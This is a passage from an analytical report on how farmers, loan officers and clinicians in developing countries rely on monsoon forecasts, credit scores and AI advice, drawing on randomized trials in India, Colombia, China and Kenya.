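Here *s* is the standard deviation of the farmer's own uncertainty and *e* is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors. A forecast that falls within a week of the true date 74% of the time has an *e* of about 6 days. A farmer with an *s* of 10 days should move about 70% of the way to the forecast, and one with an *s* of 4 days about 30%. Allowing for those who declined the forecast, the farmers moved about 30% of the way. That would be right if they already knew the date to within a few days, which is unlikely where the date varies by weeks.

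This suggests under-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Random errors in placing the beans would make the shift seem smaller than it was. Farmers also had reason to discount the accuracy figures, because these came largely from running the model on past years, not from forecasts anyone had used. Some experts had doubts too. Koll, a climate scientist, told the news agency IPS that the Potsdam forecasts have "limited application" because they do not come from a full dynamic model of the climate like the IMD's.

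### Good news and bad news

The 2022 forecast was for the monsoon to arrive on an average date, which was bad news for farmers who had expected it early and good news for those who had expected it late. Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into thirds by when they had expected the monsoon and compared each third with control farmers who had similar expectations.

| Effect of the forecast | Bad news (expected early rains) | As expected | Good news (expected late rains) |
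|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22%* | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on inputs | −9% | −4% | +31%* |
| Farmers growing a cash crop | +1.5 points | +4.5 points | +17 points* |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Farmers' decisions about land responded about equally to good and bad news. Their spending appeared to respond more to good news, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this. The good-news and bad-news groups clearly differed in land, spending and cash crops. Before the trial, the researchers had planned to divide farmers into two groups by prior belief. They used three because about 40% of farmers had expected a date within the forecast range.

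Farmers who received good news also hedged. They were 14 percentage points more likely than similar control farmers to add a crop, but no more likely to drop one. A farmer can follow a forecast on one field and ignore it on the next, an option that a nurse deciding whether to give an antibiotic doesn't have.

The changes in investment were surprisingly large for such a small shift in beliefs. Among control farmers, those at the 75th percentile of expected monsoon dates invested 0.14 standard deviations less than those at the 25th. Good news raised investment by 0.31 standard deviations, more than twice that gap. The forecast may also have encouraged cautious farmers to invest by reducing uncertainty, although farmers whose expectations it confirmed did not invest more. Alternatively, the beans used to measure beliefs may have captured only part of what farmers learned.

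### Did following the forecast pay?

The profit data do not show that acting on the forecast helped farmers. Farmers who received bad news spent about $130 less on inputs but earned about $400 less from farming, so judging by these figures, they would have done better to ignore a correct forecast. The estimate is imprecise, and floods in early July, which the forecast did not cover, damaged many farms. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who received good news had 57% higher output, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The estimated effect of bad news on profit was still negative in this group.

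Measures of living standards were more favourable. Food consumption per person rose by 7% across all farmers offered the forecast, although the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. An index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations, with the largest gain among farmers who had received bad news. These farmers may have earned more outside farming. Their non-farm business profits rose by an estimated $80, but that figure is also very uncertain.

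The trial could not test over-reliance. Every forecast village received the same prediction, and it came true, so a farmer who believed it blindly would have seemed to judge it as well as one who weighed it carefully. Although the trial produced plenty of data on how farmers respond to a forecast, it included only one case of a forecast being right or wrong.

The results from the insurance group add to the fertiliser trials' evidence on financial risk. Insurance gave farmers no information about the weather, but those who expected early or average rains invested more when insured, apparently because fear of loss had been holding them back. No group received both insurance and the forecast, so the trial cannot show whether protection from loss would have led farmers to follow the forecast more closely.

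### Farmers and the government's forecasts

The best evidence on how farmers treat poor forecasts comes from the India Meteorological Department's forecasts of total monsoon rainfall, issued since 1895. These have skill, meaning that they predict local rainfall, in some parts of India and almost none in others. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, followed farmers in a group of closely studied villages over several years. A pessimistic forecast reduced investment at planting by more than 18% where forecasts had skill and by 4.4% where they had little. An abstract of their earlier paper, *Forecasting Profitability*, makes the stronger claim that farmers respond "not at all when there is no skill".

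These studies are not randomized. Farmers cannot influence the forecast, so comparing optimistic and pessimistic years is fairly safe, but areas with accurate forecasts may differ from others in other ways. The 2014 version, Rosenzweig and Udry's *Forecasting Profitability*, found the same pattern in a survey covering 17 states, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to a few villages. It also notes that farmers may have applied some of the fertiliser counted as planting investment after the first rains. Where forecasts are accurate, farmers responding to the rain would then appear to be responding to the forecast.

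If the pattern is real, farmers filter advice by its source. They seem to have learned over many years whether the IMD's forecasts are worth following in their district. Selectivity instead measures whether they can tell when a particular year's forecast is wrong.

Rosenzweig and Udry calculate that, where forecasts have skill, a correct one raises profits by 11.5% for a typical difference between a good and a bad season. They take the loss from a wrong forecast to be the same size. A farmer who follows a forecast with accuracy *q* can then expect to gain:

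(2*q* − 1) × 11.5%

At 74% accuracy the average gain is 5.5%, and at 60% it is 2.3%. At 50% it is zero, but the farmer still has losses in some years. Rosenzweig and Udry quote a 2012 news report about Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the IMD stood by its prediction of a normal monsoon. The rains failed and his fields dried out. Judged by the outcome, he relied too much on the forecast, but he could not have known from his fields in June that it was wrong.

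### Advice that farmers can check only afterwards

A doctor in Lahore could check the AI's diagnosis against the case notes, and a Kenyan clinical officer can count a child's breaths again, but a farmer has no comparable way to check a forecast. The farmer can weigh it against other signs of the coming season. If those signs carry little information, a sensible farmer will follow right and wrong forecasts about equally often, so selectivity will be close to zero even when farmers are careful.

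The farmer can still judge the forecaster's record, but only slowly, with one forecast a year. If the forecast says only whether the season will be good or bad, and is right 74% of the time, the farmer would need about 25 seasons to distinguish it from coin tosses by the usual statistical standards. A forecast that gives a range of dates would take fewer seasons to judge, because a guessed range would rarely be right.

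Learning is faster with short-range forecasts. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied a service that phones more than 27,000 coffee farmers in Karnataka with a five-day rain forecast. They describe trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after each forecast:

new trust = (1 − *g*) × old trust + *g* × *a*

Here *a* is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *g* shrinks with experience. In their illustration, *g* is 0.2 for the first forecast and 0.02 for the tenth. If a farmer's trust is 0.70, an error in the first forecast lowers it to 0.56, but an error in the tenth lowers it only to 0.69. The coffee farmers reach their tenth forecast in under two months. Farmers who get one monsoon forecast a year need ten years, so a wrong forecast in the first season could lower their trust for a long time.

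The coffee farmers answered about 61% of calls after a correct forecast and 9 percentage points fewer after one that had wrongly predicted rain. Comparing each farmer's own calls over time gives a smaller drop of 4.5 points. The drop was also smaller among farmers whose first five forecasts had been right. The weather determined which forecasts were wrong, so this is a natural experiment, not a randomized one.

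Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since farmers do not know how accurate a new service is. To see whether they overreact, Surendra and colleagues had 1,212 farmers play a game in which a random draw produced rain exactly as often as the forecasts stated. An 80% forecast failed one time in five, and a failure carried no information about the next round. But farmers who had just seen a forecast fail picked the better of two forecasts about 84% of the time, compared with the usual 87%, and they staked less on their choice. This resembles the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues found, though the effect on choices was small.

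The team also randomly assigned some villages to receive extra calls explaining that an 80% chance of rain is not a guarantee. Farmers who got these calls reacted less strongly to forecast errors, but their overall answer rate was about 3 percentage points lower, probably because they were tired of being called.

Farmers in Telangana judged the forecast by what it had predicted. Their trust in it rose over the season and was no lower among those whose crops had flooded.

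### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

Farmers cannot check a monsoon forecast in time, so someone else has to check the model before its forecasts go out. India's agriculture ministry took this approach in 2025, when it sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative at the University of Chicago, which worked with the ministry, reports that the forecasts went out four weeks ahead. According to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025), the programme covered 13 states, and the organisation tested the wording of the messages with farmers.

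In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (February 2026), Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested how well six AI weather models predict the date when continuous rain begins in each area, because planting depends on it. The two best were Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European weather centre ECMWF, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. The team combined these two with historical rainfall records from the India Meteorological Department (IMD).

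Masiwal and colleagues found that the AI models had skill at forecasting weeks ahead when tested on data they had not been trained on. The 2025 forecasts also predicted an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance. This was valuable because a farmer who had planted at the first rains could have lost the seedlings in that dry spell. After this success, farmers may trust the next forecast more than a single season justifies.

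These results concern the accuracy of the forecasts. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* goes further, saying the programme helped farmers decide when to plant and whether to buy more seed, switch crops or wait. Showing this would require comparing them with similar farmers who did not get the messages. The nearest randomized evidence is the Telangana trial, but it used a different model, and surveyors explained the forecast in person, which may have more effect than a text message. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) suggests that an earlier service changed little because its forecasts were lost among up to a hundred messages a month. The same review lists five randomized trials that estimated the value of weather forecasts. Four found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer, and the fifth is the Telangana trial.

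A mistake by an AI adviser in a Nairobi clinic affects one patient, but a wrong monsoon forecast misleads a whole region in the same season. It can also harm people who never received it. Rosenzweig and Udry estimate that a pessimistic IMD forecast raises the share of agricultural workers who leave their villages at planting time by 2.4 percentage points, or 37%. If the forecast is wrong, some of them will miss the farm work that comes with the rain.

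## Colombia and China: credit scores and algorithms in lending decisions

A lender learns within months whether a borrower repays, so it can check a credit score much faster than a farmer can check a monsoon forecast. But it learns this only about the people it lent to, which is one reason lending studies rarely report how often loan officers accept right and wrong advice.

### How a lender decides on a small loan

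Small businesses in Colombia rarely have audited accounts, so BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to them, sends loan officers to collect the figures. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, describe how an officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal.

The officer takes the application to a committee that includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee can approve the loan, refuse it, or change its size and length, but headquarters sets the interest rate. If the members can't decide, they refer the case to a regional manager or send the officer to collect more information. Both options are expensive, since a regional manager earns at least four times as much as a loan officer.

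Suppose a loan earns the bank $100 if the borrower repays and loses $300 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of default is *d*, the bank can expect to earn:

(1 − *d*) × $100 − *d* × $300

This is positive as long as *d* is below 25%, so the committee has to judge on which side of 25% the applicant falls.

A credit score is a statistical estimate of *d*. BancaMia's score used facts such as age, location, years in business and late payments, along with officers' ratings of qualities such as how well organised the business seemed. A model can weigh many facts at once, which people find hard. A 2022 study by Liu, cited in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found that officers at a Chinese lender used fewer of the recorded facts than a machine-learning model did and gave more weight to striking ones.

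Loan officers also know things about borrowers that forms don't record. Chen and colleagues studied a lender in Zhejiang, China, where one officer noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Economists call this soft information because others can't easily verify it, which also makes it easy for an officer to exaggerate it to help a friend.

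### A randomized score in Colombia

Paravisini and Schoar tested BancaMia's new credit score in eight urban branches for four months from November 2010. As a committee began to discuss each application, a research assistant randomly assigned it to one of three groups. Loan officers had already collected the information by then, so the assignment could not affect how carefully they did it.

| | No score | Score from the start | Decision first, then score |
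|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average discussion | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| In default after 12 months, among loans issued | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjustment, providing the score in either way raised the share of applications that committees decided by 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.1), which cut the number of undecided cases by about 40%. Committees also spent 16% longer on each application. The extra time went mostly to the applications that took longest, and committees spent more time and reached more decisions on larger loans. They seem to have worked through difficult cases that they would otherwise have left undecided.

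These figures don't show whether committees followed the score. The score estimated a risk but did not recommend a decision, so committees had no advice to follow or reject. They also approved nearly every application that reached them, and mostly decided how much to lend.

### Deciding before the score appeared

In the third group, the committee made a provisional decision with the same information as the control group, but knew that the score would appear immediately afterwards. It could then revise the decision. This group separates two ways a score could change a committee's behaviour. The score could tell members something they didn't know, or it could make them work harder because others could soon compare their decision with the score.

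If the score mattered only as information, the committee would do best to wait for it, so it would make careless provisional decisions and often change them after seeing the score. If the prospect of being checked against the score mattered, the committee would assess applications carefully before the score appeared.

The results support the second explanation. Committees reached a provisional decision 3.9 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 7.6), and a final decision 5.2 points more often. About three quarters of the increase therefore came before anyone had seen the score. After seeing it, committees changed their decision in only 8 of 523 cases. In seven of these, they approved a loan they had meant to refer to the regional manager, and in the eighth they referred one they had meant to approve.

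Paravisini and Schoar suggest that committee members cared about their reputations, since their pay didn't depend on the score. A member who praises a relative's application looks bad if the committee then sees a poor score. A good score can also protect the committee if the loan later fails, which may make members more willing to decide. The first motive encourages careful judgement, but the second could lead members to defer to the score to avoid blame. It isn't possible to tell from the trial which motive was at work.

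Researchers asked these committees for a provisional decision, which is easy to make because it can be changed, so the request alone may have prompted some decisions. A fourth group, asked for a provisional decision but never shown a score, would have tested this. However, committees that had the score from the start also decided more cases than the control group, without being asked for a provisional decision.

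The effect also changed over time, and the change is hard to explain. In the first month, the share of applications that committees decided was about 8 percentage points higher when a score was involved. By the third month the gap had vanished, because committees had begun to decide more of the applications without scores too. Paravisini and Schoar think that committees had learned to work out the score from the file. But if the prospect of a check motivated them, knowing the likely score should not have helped when no score would appear, unless members assumed that their colleagues could work it out as well. Committees may instead have got into the habit of settling difficult cases, much as some Kenyan clinicians began to write better first drafts after weeks of alerts.

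Eight changes in 523 cases may not show extreme under-reliance, because BancaMia calculated the score from information that the committee already had. The score may usually have confirmed what the members thought. The same doubt applies to a 2020 study by Carter and Hersh, described in *Managers versus Machines* (2022). Most managers at a large bank did not change their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's insights about loans, but they may have either distrusted the algorithm or already agreed with it. The count of eight also leaves out changes to loan size, the part of the decision that committees adjusted most. The estimated effect on loan size was close to zero both before and after committees saw the score.

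### Better loans or cheaper decisions?

The trial found no clear change in defaults. Across all loans issued, including those a regional manager approved later, the default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower with the score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 2.3 points higher.

Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. This comparison avoids the problem of committees learning from one application to the next, but the researchers did not choose the branches at random. In the branches with scores, the default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower and the return on loans was 1.5 percentage points higher, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The number of loans and the total amount lent hardly changed.

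The bank therefore clearly saved its managers' time, but the evidence that it made better loans is weak. There is also no sign that committees stopped using soft information once they had a credit score. If they had stopped, defaults would probably have risen.

### Does advice replace effort?

A later experiment in purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm suggests that the effect of AI advice depends on who sees it. Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, summarises the experiment in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. When only managers saw the AI's recommendations, buyers worked harder, partly because their managers could now check on them. When the buyers saw the recommendations themselves, they put in less effort and relied too much on the AI, and costs rose.

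In Colombia, by contrast, committees spent longer on applications even when they had the score from the start. This may be because the score left them with most of the work, since they still had to choose the size and length of the loan. A recommendation that included those terms would have left them less to do.

Lu and colleagues also tried to increase effort through wording alone. In a microlending experiment, they told loan evaluators that primary authority over the decision was theirs, not the AI's. These evaluators processed the information more deeply and felt more responsible. According to the summary, their decisions were no worse, but this does not show that the extra thought improved them.

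### Overruling an algorithm at an Asian microlender

Two field experiments come closer to measuring whether people overrule an algorithm at the right time. Lu and Zhang ran the first with what *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) calls a "large Asian microloan company". Microlenders of this kind often have little soft information. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) describes a leading Asian platform where applicants submit details such as age, income and a copy of their identity card, and the platform assigns each application at random to a trained employee.

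Lu and Zhang varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine, and whether it explained its predictions. Evaluators who had both extensive information and the explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and the gap between men's and women's outcomes also narrowed. Evaluators who had only one of the two could not improve on the machine's decisions.

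According to Lu and Zhang, having both an explanation and many facts prompted evaluators to think again. A factor in the explanation drew their attention to related details they had overlooked, and some of these details revealed a mistake by the machine. This would explain why neither was enough alone, since evaluators need an explanation to know where to look and enough facts to test it.

In the second experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators first decided on each application alone, as the Nigerian health workers did with their care plans. They then saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided again. The experiment again varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they could see the rationale for the recommendation.

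The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* adds that this held in all four conditions, whereas Lu and Zhang's evaluators improved on the algorithm only when they had both information and explanations. The difference may arise because Wang and colleagues counted correct approvals and refusals, while Lu and Zhang's main result concerns defaults. Both found that explanations helped when evaluators had plenty of information. With limited information, explanations made the collaboration less valuable.

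### When overruling helps

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer, approve or refuse, in 900 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator who overrules 50 recommendations, correcting 35 mistakes and introducing 15, raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. An evaluator who overrules 200 can at best leave accuracy unchanged, because the algorithm made only 100 mistakes and at least 100 of the changes therefore turn right answers into wrong ones.

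Wang and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did, if its reasoning seemed to contradict itself. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. General differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but not to better decisions.

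Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it improved their choice of when to disagree. It seems to have made them more selective without changing their willingness to take advice, whereas Penda's coaching in Kenya had mainly affected willingness. Most of the improvement came from approving good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, and risky approvals did not increase significantly.

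Private knowledge should be another good reason to overrule an algorithm, but people often use it badly. The special issue's introduction summarises laboratory experiments on forecasting demand by Balakrishnan and colleagues. They found that people tend to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × algorithm's estimate

The weight *w* should be small when a person knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, and large otherwise. Using the same weight for every applicant can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance on the score. Suppose a loan officer always sets *w* to one half, and the lender breaks even at a default risk of 25%, as in the earlier example. The score puts the risk at 10% for each of two applicants. The officer knows that the first is about to lose his main customer, and correctly puts his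 risk at 35%. The average is 22.5%, so the officer relies too much on the score and makes a loan that should be refused. The officer has only a vague bad feeling about the second applicant and puts her risk at 45%. The average is 27.5%, so the officer relies too little on the score and refuses a loan that should be made.

In the experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced this problem. An officer who knows that the score does not include the loss of a customer has a specific reason to depart from it.

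The information officers get from applicants may also become less useful. In another microlending experiment that Lu summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 applications, and the researchers varied the share written with an LLM. When that share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not rise. When it was 60% to 75%, the applications became so alike that evaluators found them less informative and put less effort into reading them, and the resulting loans performed worse.

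### The mistakes in refusals

The lack of repayment data for refused applicants is known as the selective-labels problem. It particularly affects studies of overrides, because lenders have repayment data when an officer approves someone the algorithm would have refused, but not when an officer refuses someone the algorithm would have approved.

Suppose an algorithm recommends 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of the 700 would default. As before, a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $300. One officer refuses 100 of the recommended applicants. Another approves 100 of the 300 applicants the algorithm would have refused. In each group of 100, 20 would default and 80 would repay.

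| | Officer refuses 100 recommended applicants | Officer approves 100 applicants against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate if the lender follows the algorithm | 10% (70 of 700) | 10% (70 of 700) |
| Default rate after the overrides | 8.3% (50 of 600) | 11.3% (90 of 800) |
| Effect on profit | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |

The first officer cost the lender $2,000, because the 80 sound borrowers whom the officer turned away would have earned it $8,000 and avoiding the 20 defaults saved only $6,000. The lender can't calculate this loss, since it never sees what those 100 people would have done. The default rate fell, so the officer seems to have improved the loan book. The second officer's extra loans were profitable, but that officer seems to have made things worse.

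The records may also not show how well the second officer chose. Suppose the algorithm would have refused 300 people, of whom 120 (40%) would default if given loans. The officer approved 100 of the 300, and only 20% of those defaulted, whereas 50% of the other 200 would have. The officer chose well, but the lender sees only the 20% default rate, which looks poor beside the 10% among recommended applicants.

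The problem can also distort the algorithm. BancaMia's model was trained on loans that the bank had made. An applicant who received a loan despite a poor record probably had some other strength that an officer had noticed. A model trained on such cases may underestimate the risk of a poor record. The error might matter little while officers still screen applicants, but become expensive if they no longer do.

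Most of the hidden mistakes in Colombia would have come from the loan officers, who chose which businesses to bring to the committees. The committees refused only 0.3% of the control applications they decided. The bank discarded all information about the businesses that the loan officers did not bring.

One remedy is for a lender to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for the information. Researchers can also ask evaluators to judge old applications from people who received loans. This shows whether a refusal would have been a mistake, but only among the kinds of people who got loans. Any count of correct refusals, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, depends on a method of this sort.

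### Officers with the last word in Zhejiang

Some lending studies compare officers with an algorithm that replaced them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that car loans approved by machines defaulted 6.8% less often than those approved by people. That result can help a lender choose between the two, but it does not show how well an officer would use the machine's advice. Costello, Down and Mehta studied this by randomly giving some business lenders more freedom to adjust a machine's credit assessment. Chen and colleagues report that the extra freedom reduced credit risk on average, but the trial concerned firms extending credit to business customers and was not run in a low- or middle-income country.

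The lender in Zhejiang has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to decide with the AI's advice, because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24% and it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest loans. It also wanted to reach more small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

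The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who talks with the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The study was observational and had no control group of loans decided without officers.

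In 61% of the approved loans, the officer had overruled a recommendation to refuse. We can't calculate how often officers accepted the AI's advice, because the company kept no data on refused applicants, which it says privacy law forbids. For every 1,000 approved loans, officers overruled about 610 recommendations to refuse. That would be almost all of them if the AI had recommended refusing 650 applicants, but only one in ten if it had recommended refusing 6,100. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing cases don't affect their comparison of profits, because officers rarely refuse applicants whom the AI recommends.

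The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan it would have earned if the company had followed the AI. Officers offered credit lines that were 27% larger, at lower interest rates, so the gain came from lending more rather than from earning more per yuan. For loans that the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to other people who repaid as the actual borrowers did. This assumption favours the officers because it ignores any benefit from refusing borrowers who default. The effect is probably small, since the company eventually recovers the principal of almost every loan.

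Results varied widely around this average, and in about 43% of the loans the officer's changes lowered the estimated profit. Measured as a share of the loan's value, the profit officers added was about half a percentage point higher when they had noted that the borrower's family would help to repay, and a full percentage point lower when officer and borrower came from the same home town. Officers' personal knowledge thus seems to help the lender in some cases and allow favouritism in others.

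Chen and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion reduced officers' contribution, but their measures of aversion are doubtful. One measure is whether the officer asked to see documents, such as a business permit, that the AI had already processed. That may be a sign of distrust, but a careful officer would also do it to check the AI's work. The other is whether the borrower had loans elsewhere, on the grounds that the AI handles such complicated cases better. But officers may do badly in those cases simply because the cases are hard.

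In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by the default rate of their past loans as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more to profits, and the loss associated with home-town ties shrank. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. The company also reorganised its loan departments at about the same time, so the new rule may not have caused all these changes.

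Under the new rule, the selective-labels problem also affects officers' pay, because the default rate counts the bad loans an officer approved but not the sound applicants the officer turned away. An officer judged only on defaults would do best to refuse everyone who seemed doubtful, whatever the AI recommended. The company gave equal weight to the number of loans approved, which weakens this incentive but also gives officers who are behind their colleagues a reason to approve weak applications.

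## What the cases share and where they differ

Lenders rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided the other way, and most of the other studies also have gaps. The table compares the main cases. "Not measured" means a study did not report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The last row covers *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), in which Kenyan business owners received an AI adviser.

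| Setting | Users | Tool | Randomized | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, written cases | Doctors with AI training | Optional LLM advice | Planted errors | Not measured | Not measured | Reasoning score 14 points lower with errors |
| Kenya, 2024 audit | Clinical officers | LLM advice on request | Nothing | About 25% | 58%, perhaps inflated by prior agreement | Not measured |
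| Kenya, 2025 roll-out | Clinical officers | Automatic LLM alerts | Access | Not measured | Not measured | 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes |
| Kenya, 2025 trial | Clinical officers | Automatic LLM alerts | Access | 78% of red alerts, at least partly | 60% of red alerts, at least partly | No clear change in treatment failure |
| Nigeria, clinics | Community health extension workers | LLM feedback on care plans | Order in which physicians read the plans | 37% | 34% | No clear change in errors; nobody carried out the plans |
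| Tanzania, malaria tests | Hospital clinicians | Rapid test or blood slide | Type of test | About half of negative slides | About half of negative slides | No fall in needless malaria drugs |
| Tanzania, sick children | Clinical officers and nurses | Tablet algorithm with tests | Access | Not measured | Not measured | Antibiotics down from 70% to 23%; similar recovery |
| Rwanda, sick children | Nurses | Tablet algorithm with tests | Nothing | Not measured | Not measured | Antibiotics down from 71% to 25%; safety less certain |
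| Mexico | Maize farmers | Soil-based fertiliser advice | Type of advice and grant | Not measured | Not measured | Higher yields with grants; no clear gain in profit |
| Nigeria, farms | Rice farmers | Fertiliser app | Advice and free fertiliser | Not measured | Not measured | Profit up 10% with advice alone |
| India | Farmers in Telangana | Monsoon forecast | Forecast or insurance | Beliefs moved about 30% of the way | Not measured | No clear gain in profit |
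| Colombia | Loan committees | Credit score | Whether and when the score appeared | Not measured | Not measured | More decisions; no clear change in defaults |
| China, Zhejiang | Loan officers | AI lending recommendation | Only which officer handled each application | Not measured | Not measured | Profit 9% above the estimate for the AI alone |
| Kenya, small businesses | Owners | LLM business adviser | Access | Not measured | Not measured | No average effect; losses for weaker owners |

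### What the empty cells hide

Only four of the 14 rows have acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice, and the rates for two of those, the Kenyan audit and the malaria trial, are only rough. Three of the four also had few instances of wrong advice: 115 harmful answers in the audit, 42 unsafe alerts in the 2025 trial and 39 missed infections in the malaria trial. The Tanzanian tablet trial covered more than 44,000 consultations but has neither rate.

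Gaps in the evidence may exaggerate the difference between farmers and clinicians. Farmers seem to ignore good advice and clinicians seem to accept bad advice, but the farming trials did not establish which advice was wrong, so they could not have detected over-reliance among farmers, however common it was.

In most rows, the researchers knew what the tool had recommended and often what the user did next, but nobody rated the recommendation itself. Telangana is an exception because its single forecast came true, so there was no wrong advice to accept.

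The 2025 Kenyan trial is the only case with data on both acceptance rates and patient outcomes, and its acceptance rates cover only red alerts. One trial cannot show whether users who are better at telling good advice from bad end up with healthier patients, because that would require comparing them with users who are worse at it.

### Can the same people make both errors?

It is tempting to picture over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite ends of a scale, with trusting people at one end and sceptics at the other. The definition of selectivity shows what is right about this picture and what is missing from it:

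share of right advice refused + share of wrong advice accepted = 100% − selectivity

If selectivity stays the same, anything that makes users more willing to take advice reduces refusals of right advice and increases acceptance of wrong advice by the same number of percentage points. At least one of these errors remains unless selectivity is 100%, and both can be common when it is low.

The Nigerian health workers refused 62.7% of the right recommendations and accepted 33.5% of the wrong ones, a total of about 96%. In the 2025 Kenyan trial, clinicians did not follow 22% of the safe red alerts and at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe ones, a total of 82%. The 2024 audit suggests a similar pattern, though its two rates are not strictly comparable.

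These are group averages, so the errors could in principle belong to different people. In Nigeria, though, at least some workers must have accepted some advice and refused other advice, with little regard to whether it was right. As a group, the workers followed 52% of the right recommendations on prescriptions but only 24% of those on history and examination. If a third of them had accepted everything and the rest nothing, the overall rates would have been the same, but acceptance would have been about equal for each kind of advice.

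A worker who acts on about a third of what appears on the screen, and can't tell which third is best, will follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice even with no feeling for or against machines. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion is needed to explain these errors.

Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in all three clinical datasets, mainly because most of the advice was right. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians did not follow 206 safe alerts and followed 25 unsafe ones. Yet clinicians were much more likely to make an error when an alert was unsafe than when it was safe.

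### Explanations that researchers tested by randomizing

Several experiments tested possible reasons why users accept or refuse advice. The best evidence on how users tell good advice from bad concerns how hard the advice is to check. At the Asian microlender, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. In Lahore, showing confidence ratings beside each recommendation raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points when half the advice contained planted errors.

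Explanations don't help everywhere, though. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence accounted for how well people and AI worked together. The microlending experiments suggest a reason, since explanations helped there when evaluators also had plenty of facts to check them against. A clinician without a laboratory may understand an explanation but have no way to check it.

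The largest change in behaviour came with a grant in Mexico, where 7% of farmers bought the recommended fertiliser package without the grant and at least 81% bought it with one. The grant provided cash as well as reducing the possible loss, so the result does not isolate the effect of stakes. It also shows only that farmers were willing to follow advice, not that they could tell good advice from bad.

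No clinical trial varied the stakes, and comparing the Nigerian and Kenyan results provides almost no evidence about their effect. The Nigerian workers, whose plans nobody carried out, followed less of the right advice than the Kenyan clinicians, who were treating real patients, but the Kenyan figure counts partial compliance with compulsory red windows.

Some of the evidence on existing habits comes from randomized comparisons. Tanzanian clinicians, who were in the habit of prescribing malaria drugs, acted on nearly all positive malaria tests but ignored about half of the negative ones. The test results were not randomized, but a later trial randomized workshops and text messages aimed at the habit, and these sharply reduced the use of malaria drugs after negative tests.

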